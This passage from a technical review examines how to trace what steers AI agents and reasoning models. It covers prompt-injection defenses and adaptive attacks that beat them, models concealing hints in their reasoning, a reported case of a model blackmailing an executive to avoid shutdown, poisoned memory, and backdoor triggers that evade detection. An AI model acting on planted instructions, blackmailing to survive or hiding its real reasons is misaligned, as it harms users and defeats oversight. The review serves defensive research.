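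In the masked run, the agent has no other task to finish, so it may follow a planted instruction several steps earlier than in the original run. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call the agent has made in the masked run. It compares only the calls, because the text around them can differ between the runs even when the agent follows the attacker's instruction in both. When the researchers compared whole responses instead of calls alone, attack success against GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

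Those figures are for the most effective of four attack templates on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. Without a defense, the same template succeeded 51.03% of the time. But MELON also reduced benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, from 80.41% to 68.04%, and its second run doubled the number of model calls.

MELON raised false alarms in nine harmless runs, all of which involved a user telling the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks because nobody had verified the instructions. They may be right, but the user did ask the agent to follow them, and MELON can't distinguish a genuine to-do list from one that an attacker has edited. It could also stop the agent from forwarding a contract when both the user and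 a message asked for this, because the masked run would forward it too.

*AgentSentry* (2026) extends this idea. It runs the agent with the original input and with the masked input, then compares these runs with others in which it has cleaned the tool result.

### Comparing the request with each outside span

CausalArmor, from Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measures the influence of the request and the outside content on the same scale. When the agent proposes a consequential action, CausalArmor computes the leave-one-out effect of the user's request and of each outside span, where a span is one tool result. It divides each effect by the number of tokens in the agent's output, which includes the reasoning written with the call:

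*Δ̄*(span) = leave-one-out effect of the span ÷ number of tokens in the output.

It then flags every outside span for which

*Δ̄*(span) > *Δ̄*(request) − *τ*.

At the default margin *τ* of zero, CausalArmor flags a span only if it had more effect than the request. A larger margin makes the test more cautious, so it flags more spans, and a very large margin flags them all. Dividing by length makes no difference at a margin of zero, because it shrinks both effects equally. It matters at other margins because a long output would otherwise produce larger effects than a short one.

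Suppose the user asks for a summary of the messages, and the assistant opens each message with a separate tool call. It then proposes to forward the contract to the address in message three, in an output of 20 tokens. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Removed from the context | Log-probability of the output | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | | |
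| User's request | −5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Message one | −4.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Message three | −64 | 60 | 3.00 |

With a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags message three because 3.00 is greater than 0.05. With a margin of 0.04, the threshold falls to 0.01 and CausalArmor also flags message one. The request's effect is small because the opened messages stay in the context during the test, so the calculation leaves out the request's earlier role in making the assistant open the mailbox.

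CausalArmor has the agent choose its action again instead of blocking the call outright. First, a language model rewrites the flagged spans, with instructions to remove commands and keep facts relevant to the user's request. CausalArmor then replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a placeholder before the agent chooses again.

Kim and colleagues show why CausalArmor must remove the agent's reasoning as well as the planted text. In one test, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announced a rent increase, but an attacker had added a demand for a payment, supposedly to unlock the full document. CausalArmor removed the demand, but the agent had already written a plan to pay, and it sent the money. When CausalArmor also masked the reasoning, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across the AgentDojo experiments,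 masking the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

### Results in a harder setting

Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an agent serves customers of a simulated shop. The attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalog during it, and can delete information the agent needs. The table shows results for Gemini-3-Pro on 115 tasks, averaged over five runs. Latency is relative to that of the undefended agent when there is no attack.

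| Defense | Attack success | Benign utility | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.87% | 73.57% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.70% | 65.04% | 1.06 |
| PIGuard, a trained detector | 5.57% | 55.13% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.65% | 70.96% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor stopped slightly more attacks than the detector, and the agent remained far more useful. But the experiments only tested an attacker that adapted to the conversation, not one that searched for text that gets past CausalArmor's own test, which is harder to defend against.

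Utility fell more on AgentDojo. CausalArmor kept attack success at or below 0.11% for Gemini-3-Pro, but the model's benign utility fell from 92.78% to 86.60%. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 89.44% to 82.47%. Cleaning every tool result instead reduced Gemini-3-Pro's utility further, to 77.32%, and took longer.

Closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities CausalArmor needs, so a small open model computes them as a proxy. Earlier tests of AttriBoT's proxies covered only question answering, so Kim and colleagues tested proxies from three model families on planted instructions, with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. Gemma models, from the same developer as Gemini, gave the best balance of speed and security.

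The researchers judged the proxies by how many attacks got through. The results show that a proxy can separate attacks from ordinary decisions well enough to be useful, but not that it relies on the same text as the agent. In these attacks the planted span usually had by far the largest effect, so even a rough estimate could be enough to find it.

Influence is harder to detect when it is spread over several spans, because each span's leave-one-out effect can be small. Kim and colleagues found that one span still tended to dominate at the final call in AgentDojo's multi-step attacks. They acknowledge that this may not hold against every attacker, and suggest scoring groups of spans in future work.

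### What the safety bound assumes

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. If an agent takes *T* steps and could choose among *M* malicious actions at each one, then

P(any malicious action) ≤ *T* × *M* × e^(−(*β* + *γ*)).

The limit shrinks exponentially as *β* and *γ* grow. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions, *β* = 6 and *γ* = 4, it is about 0.002. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, it is 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

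Both quantities are assumptions about how the agent behaves after the cleaning:

- *β* is the agent's own preference for the right action. With the cleaned spans deleted altogether, the log-probability of the right action must exceed that of every malicious action by at least *β*, at every step.
- *γ* is the contribution of the cleaned text. Putting the cleaned spans back must favor the right action over every malicious one by at least *γ*.

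The margin test doesn't guarantee either assumption. If it misses a planted span, that span stays in the context while the agent's preference is measured, and *β* may be negative. If the cleaning model leaves part of the instruction, *γ* may be negative. The bound therefore describes how safe the agent is once detection and cleaning have worked. As support, the researchers cite high benign utility and measurements in which cleaning restored the request's influence, but they did not estimate *β* or *γ* for each malicious action.

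### Weakening the outside content

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's request in place and tries to reduce the power of all other text to direct the agent while keeping the facts in it. Deleting message three would remove its facts along with its instructions, so a legitimate call that needed an address from it would disappear too.

A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three stages:

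1. It turns structured data, such as text laid out like a tool call, into ordinary sentences.
2. It changes commands into third-person statements. An order to forward the contract would become a remark that, according to the message, someone should forward it.
3. It weakens claims that one thing requires another. "Payment to A is required" becomes a statement that the text calls a payment relevant.

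AttriGuard normally uses the first two stages. It then shows the agent the user's request, the agent's own recorded actions and the weakened tool results, and has the agent choose its next action again. Replaying the recorded actions matters because two unconstrained runs of an agent soon diverge for harmless reasons, such as opening messages in a different order. With the history fixed, a difference in the next action is more likely to come from the weakened text.

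This design measures a direct effect. If the assistant's earlier reasoning had adopted the plan to forward the contract, the replay would contain that reasoning, and the assistant might still make the call even though message three originally caused it. CausalArmor's masking removes such reasoning, but only after the margin test has flagged a span.

AttriGuard allows some differences between the calls, since an agent may word the same email differently each time. A proposed call fails if the replay doesn't use the same tool, and passes if the arguments match apart from formatting. Otherwise, a language model reads the user's request and both versions of the call, and judges whether the proposed one serves the request. AttriGuard blocks a failed call and returns a warning, so the agent can continue with the user's task.

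Running the task on weakened text would be simpler, but the agent would lose details it needs. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, doing so reduced benign utility from 70.59% to 61.76%. Using only the first stage of rewriting raised utility but let 12.17% of attacks through, compared with none at the normal setting.

AttriGuard reduced attack success to 0% against four fixed attack templates for all four models tested. On Gemini-2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, only AttriGuard and CaMeL stopped every attack. With Gemini, the agent completed 67% of harmless tasks under AttriGuard but only 38% under CaMeL, which plans its actions before it reads outside content. He and colleagues report that AttriGuard typically reduces utility by about 3%, but Llama's utility fell by roughly 20% on long travel-booking tasks. Each legitimate call has to pass its own test, so a false alarm is more likely in a long task.

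The agent used about twice as many tokens on Llama, and the average time per task rose from 14 to 41 seconds. The token count excludes tokens used by the extra model that rewrites and judges. More importantly, the researchers removed 62 of the benchmark's 944 attack cases before testing. Some of those attacks only changed what the agent wrote. In others, the user had let the decision depend on content that an attacker could edit.

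### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defense with a fixed attack template doesn't show how it performs against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. An automated search described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, even though it was given no description of how the defense worked. The search found texts that produced the malicious call in the real run but not in the masked one.

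He and colleagues adapted the same kind of search to test AttriGuard. Their attacker knew how each defense worked, saw which calls it had blocked, and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. AttriGuard used all three stages of rewriting. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded against Gemini-2.5. The last column shows the effect of allowing more attempts.

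| Defense | Fixed attacks | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard's rate is based on four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. On Llama-3.3-70B, AttriGuard let through 9.8% of attacks, while the best alternative let through 24.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain an advantage this large, although the researchers were testing their own defense.

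All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent looking for information might reasonably do that anyway, so the planted text needed very little influence, and the agent still made the call after AttriGuard weakened the text. The test works best when the attacker's goal is clearly unrelated to the user's task.

Other studies also find a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses that blocked most fixed attacks, including MELON, let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defenses on newly generated cases in November. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 20% with MELON, while none of the older benchmark cases selected for comparison succeeded in any setup.

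Stronger models still need such defenses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker could use the full budget of attempts. The published tests of CausalArmor and AttriGuard used older models, so it is uncertain how much either would add to Gemini 4 Argon's resistance.

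### When the user lets a document decide

All these defenses treat strong influence from outside content as a warning sign. But a user may want a document to decide what happens. Suppose the user tells the assistant to send the contract to the address in message three. The assistant can't guess the address, so deleting message three makes the call extremely unlikely, just as it did in the attack. Invented per-token effects show the problem:

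| Situation | Effect of request | Effect of message three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the address | 4.50 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| The user asks for the address in message three | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| Message three contains a planted instruction | 0.05 | 3.00 | −2.95 |

At a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags message three in both of the last two rows. Moving the address from the request to the message changes the score by 6.00, while replacing the legitimate request with an attack lowers it by only another 1.45.

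Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, found this pattern in a controlled test. They built 24 cases involving sending money or email, or adding people to meetings or chat groups. In each case, they kept the authorized action the same but moved one necessary value, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They then calculated a score like CausalArmor's, using two models.

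The harmless move made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. Unauthorized actions looked even more like attacks on average, so the score contained some information about attacks. But the harmless move shifted the score more, on average, than the change from an authorized to an unauthorized action did. No threshold cleanly separated authorized from unauthorized actions. At settings that flagged no authorized actions, the test caught only 25% of unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

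CausalArmor's code was not available for this test, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the score from its published description. A false flag does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks the call, because the cleaning model may keep the account number. In a separate check on harmless tasks, the reconstruction triggered cleaning at 18 of 26 decisions. The cleaning added time, but the researchers did not show that it made the tasks fail.

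The landlord's notice shows how much depends on the cleaning. The user had asked the agent to follow the notice, and a single tool result contained both the genuine rent increase and the planted demand. A high score for that result would have been correct even without the attack. The cleaning model, which had access to the user's request, had to determine which instruction to keep.

AttriGuard's replay should handle the address in message three better, since the weakened message still contains the address. But in the constructed cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge was stricter with unauthorized calls, but more of those calls matched the replay exactly and so never reached the judge. The researchers supplied the actions themselves, so these rates don't describe what an agent would do on its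 own. AgentWatcher, which combines tracing with written rules, flagged every action, authorized or not, when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

AttriGuard did better in live runs. Across 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, each repeated five times, the unauthorized outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and the agent then completed the authorized action in 12 of those cases. But it also blocked nine legitimate proposals, and the agent never recovered the result the user wanted in any of them. The version tested also had a fault that let 18 of 168 consequential calls skip the usual check after an earlier block. The researchers reported the fault and showed that a small patch restored the check.

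### Checking permission separately

Influence and permission therefore need separate tests. *PROVISO* (2026) proposes that outside content may supply values for an action but may not change the user's objective. Message three could then provide the address for a contract the user wants to send, but could not make the assistant start sending contracts. This rule is harder to apply to a to-do list, whose purpose is to set new objectives. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) allows outside content to authorize actions within the scope the user has delegated. A user who says "follow this recipe" would authorize the cooking steps but not a bank transfer hidden among them.

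Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, build the separation into a defense called AttnLocate. A small network uses the agent's attention weights to mark the span that appears to have guided a tool call. A second component looks up who provided the span and compares that provider's authority with the minimum the call requires. A developer can change these permissions without retraining the network. In tests with ten agent setups, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones.

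AttnLocate needs access to the model's attention weights, and high attention doesn't prove that removing a span would change the call. AttnLocate's decisions also depend on how finely the developer divides the sources. If the whole mailbox counts as one provider, a message from the client has the same authority as one from a stranger.

Even a perfect account of influence and permission wouldn't reveal every bad outcome. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to read a file and invite whoever it lists. If an attacker changes the name in the file, the agent still uses the same tools, source and permissions as it would have without the attack. The paper excludes such cases from its tests because blocking them would override the user's decision to trust the file. Preventing the wrong invitation would require checking the file or showing the user the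 name before the agent sends anything.

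## Can tracing expose influences the model does not mention?

Removing text from a context can reveal an influence that the model never mentions, as long as the investigator thinks to test that text. To find out how often models leave influences out, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

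### Hints that change answers

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They attributed an answer to an authority, or biased the worked examples in the prompt so that their answers followed a pattern. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, this shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the changes.

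In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Training can widen the gap between what influences a model and what it mentions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, led one model to exploit hints more, but the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic problems where 75% of the hints were correct. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention hints much more often.

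Young repeated the Anthropic design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all favoring the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

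| Content of the hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

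The two methods disagree most about the professor hint, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on one. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% by one method and 94.8% by the other, both far above Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

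The models disclosed the hint least often, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, when it was a claim about an earlier turn. An agent in a long session has many earlier answers of its own to stay consistent with, so this kind of influence may be common. However, Young only told the models that they had answered before, and a real earlier answer might have a different effect.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Some keywords were common words, such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches may have been unrelated to the hint. Even so, someone reading only the final answers would have missed most of the apparent disclosures.

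In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe published a replication that includes stronger models, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received 60 science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, this time with a hint, a wrong answer in a metadata tag. The researchers took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. The full reasoning of closed models generally isn't public, so GPT-5.5 may have mentioned some hints in text that the researchers couldn't see.

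They also tried hints that the model had to calculate. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on, the hint "(X + D) mod 4" gives 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and so points to C. Most models rarely followed such hints without writing out the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but almost always openly. An influence is therefore easier to spot when the model has to work through it in writing. An order to forward a contract needs no such work, so it is more like the simple hint.

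### Asking the model for its reasons

If an investigator asks the assistant why it forwarded the contract, the reply is a new output and may not identify the text that caused the earlier action. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models used hints but generated text denying that they had seen any.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by inserting a sentence into a model's own reasoning. In one request, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models almost always included Einstein. They then inserted an instruction to leave Einstein out, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had misused Einstein's name), and asked the model why its list didn't include him. They used 50 such requests and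 ran each one 100 times per model and condition.

| Model | Lists with the item, nothing inserted | Absurd reason inserted | Plausible reason inserted | Disclosure of absurd reason | Disclosure of plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

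The inserted sentences clearly changed the lists, but the models usually gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover different fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question even when the model kept the item in its list. That would lower the disclosure rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, but it can't explain the rates for Qwen3-8B, which left the item out at least 86% of the time.

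A reason the model does give may also have little effect on its behavior. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some of the runs where the model blackmailed the executive, it wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing those sentences and letting the model continue hardly changed what it did. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

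Citations have the same weakness, because a message can support an action without having caused it. If the assistant cites message two as its reason for forwarding the contract, the investigator can test that claim by removing message two and checking whether the assistant still forwards the contract.

### Effects that outlast their cause

A model's written reasoning is part of its computation even when it is a poor explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat this reasoning as external working memory rather than a message to a reader. An early span of text can shape the reasoning, which can then affect the output even without the span.

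For example, once the assistant has written that it must forward the contract, deleting message three may change nothing, so the message will look harmless. The same can happen in a long conversation, where an early message shapes the assistant's replies, which then shape later ones.

Whether to regenerate the reasoning or hold it fixed depends on the question being asked. In the earlier invented figures, the assistant forwards the contract 90% of the time when the context contains both the instruction and the reasoning that the instruction influenced.

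| Question | Instruction | Reasoning | Chance of forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the contract have gone out if the instruction had never arrived? | Deleted | Regenerated | 1% |
| Would deleting the instruction now stop the assistant? | Deleted | Held fixed | 60% |
| Can the instruction work without the reasoning it produced? | Kept | Taken from a clean run | 20% |

An investigator who wants to know whether message three caused the behavior needs the 1% figure, which requires restarting the run from before the message arrived. The 60% figure is useful to someone trying to rescue a session in progress, because it shows that deleting the message isn't enough. This is why CausalArmor also masks the agent's reasoning.

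Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the same approach to hints. Writing P(hint, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer, they define

direct effect = P(hint, clean reasoning) − P(no hint, clean reasoning),
indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, clean reasoning).

The model writes clean reasoning without the hint and hinted reasoning with it. In the email example, the two effects are 19 and 59 points, and neither includes the 11 points that depend on both the instruction and the reasoning.

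In three small models, reasoning that never mentioned a professor's hint still made the hinted answer more likely. When a metadata tag gave the answer, most of its effect was direct rather than through the reasoning. Other prompts used black squares to mark the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question, and most of the squares' effect usually passed through the reasoning. But when Qwen3-32B, a larger model, was given the metadata tag, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

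Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning which omits a hint is often incomplete rather than false. When they sampled repeatedly from one small model, the chance of getting at least one mention of the professor in 16 attempts was close to 90%. More attempts hardly helped in the small models when the hint was a metadata tag or black squares. The 90% figure may be too high, because only 36% of the mentions reported by their detection model were real, and false alarms add up over 16 attempts. Incomplete reasoning can also hide a cause from an investigator just as well as false reasoning can.

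Macar and colleagues followed a hint's influence sentence by sentence in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each of 40 questions, they chose reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as more sentences were included, with no single decisive sentence. Hinted reasoning also contained "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering, 30% less often.

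The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". But they chose only reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so some of the increase would probably have appeared without any hint. A random sample of hinted reasoning would give a fairer estimate. When an influence is spread in small amounts across many sentences like this, removing one sentence may have almost no effect, but removing the hint and regenerating the reasoning can still expose the influence.

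### Decisive sentences in a model's reasoning

Other reasoning does depend on a few sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for such sentences in 20 math solutions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote, averaging 144 sentences each. They compared three ways of tracing influence between sentences.

Resampling measures how much a sentence changes the final answer. The researchers let the model finish 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. They ignored runs in which the new sentence meant nearly the same as the old one. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

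importance = Σ *p*(answer without the sentence) × ln[ *p*(answer without the sentence) ÷ *p*(answer with the sentence) ].

The sum covers all possible answers. If a sentence about urgency raised the chance of forwarding the contract from 20% to 90%, its importance would be 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36. A sentence that made no difference would score zero.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth step, which led to the correct answer, 19. Some earlier studies had measured a sentence's importance by forcing the model to answer immediately after it. That test missed the importance of this step because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had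 more influence than calculations, which often carried out an earlier plan.

A removed idea may return a few sentences later, especially if the text that prompted it is still in the context. *Thought Branches* therefore resampled until the idea no longer returned. It also found that handwritten replacement sentences had much less effect on blackmail than sentences the model wrote at that point, so an investigator should let the model write the replacement.

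Receiver heads are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. To find them, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, then looked for heads in which a few sentences stood out. The model has 1,920 heads, and ablating 512 receiver heads lowered its accuracy on a set of math problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Ablating a comparison set of 512 heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%, though this set included some receiver heads from layers where they were the majority. Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

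Attention suppression prevents all later text from attending to one sentence, as in attention knockout, and measures how the model's predictions for each later sentence change. It aims to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling captures total effects. The three measures agreed only weakly:

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
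| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The correlation between receiver-head attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives. For sentences fewer than five places apart, where direct effects probably matter more, the correlation between suppression and resampling rose to 0.34.

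Weak agreement is enough to support a general pattern, such as the importance of planning sentences, but not to identify the decisive sentence in a single incident. Since reading attention weights takes little compute, an investigator could use receiver heads to choose which sentences to test first and then resample those sentences.

### Poisoned memory

An agent's saved notes can carry an influence from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned note, from propagation, in which the agent has acted on the note and written its content into new ones.

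Suppose message three causes the assistant to save the note "Contracts go to the archive address." A week later, the assistant forwards a contract because of the note and saves a record of doing so. If the investigator deletes only the original note, the record may be enough to make the assistant forward the next contract. To measure the note's total effect, the investigator has to restore the memory as it was before the assistant saved the note and rerun the later sessions.

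The memory that looks most suspicious may be harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which one retrieved memory looks malicious, but an ordinary-looking one supplies the attacker's payment details. Only neutralizing the ordinary-looking memory changes the outcome. Testing retrieved memories one at a time requires rerunning the whole task each time, and it can still miss duplicates, because when one copy is neutralized another can have the same effect.

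*MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for ranking stored memories after harm has occurred, which combines counterfactual tests with a search for structurally unusual entries. Removing the highest-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success in question answering and longer interactive tasks.

### Trigger phrases

An attacker can train a model to respond in a particular way to a rare trigger phrase and behave normally without it. Part of the cause is therefore the training, which is outside the context. When the phrase is in the context, finding it is an ordinary attribution problem, because deleting it should make the trained response disappear. Attention may also help locate it, since *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in such models concentrates on the trigger's tokens.

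Deleting a trigger phrase from the prompt doesn't explain why the model responds to it as it does. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless example in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase in the training data, and the phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Nothing in the prompt connects the phrase with French. The model learned that connection in training, so an investigator has to look for it in the weights or the training data.

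In this model, attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of layers gather the trigger's tokens at the last position. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to compare the heads that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The two sets shared three to six of their top ten heads, depending on the model's size, so the trigger works partly through the ordinary mechanism for choosing a language.

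As with planted instructions, components that detect a trigger may not control the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that many features in attention and feedforward layers reliably detected triggers that make a model switch languages, but ablating these features rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it. Ablating certain features in the residual stream did suppress the switch.

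Removing text can't reveal a trigger phrase that appears in none of the available contexts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger using only the fine-tuned model's weights. In tests on two small models, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker reduced the method's success to 0 of 16, without weakening the backdoor, by training only the layers it didn't scan and filling the scanned layers with noise.
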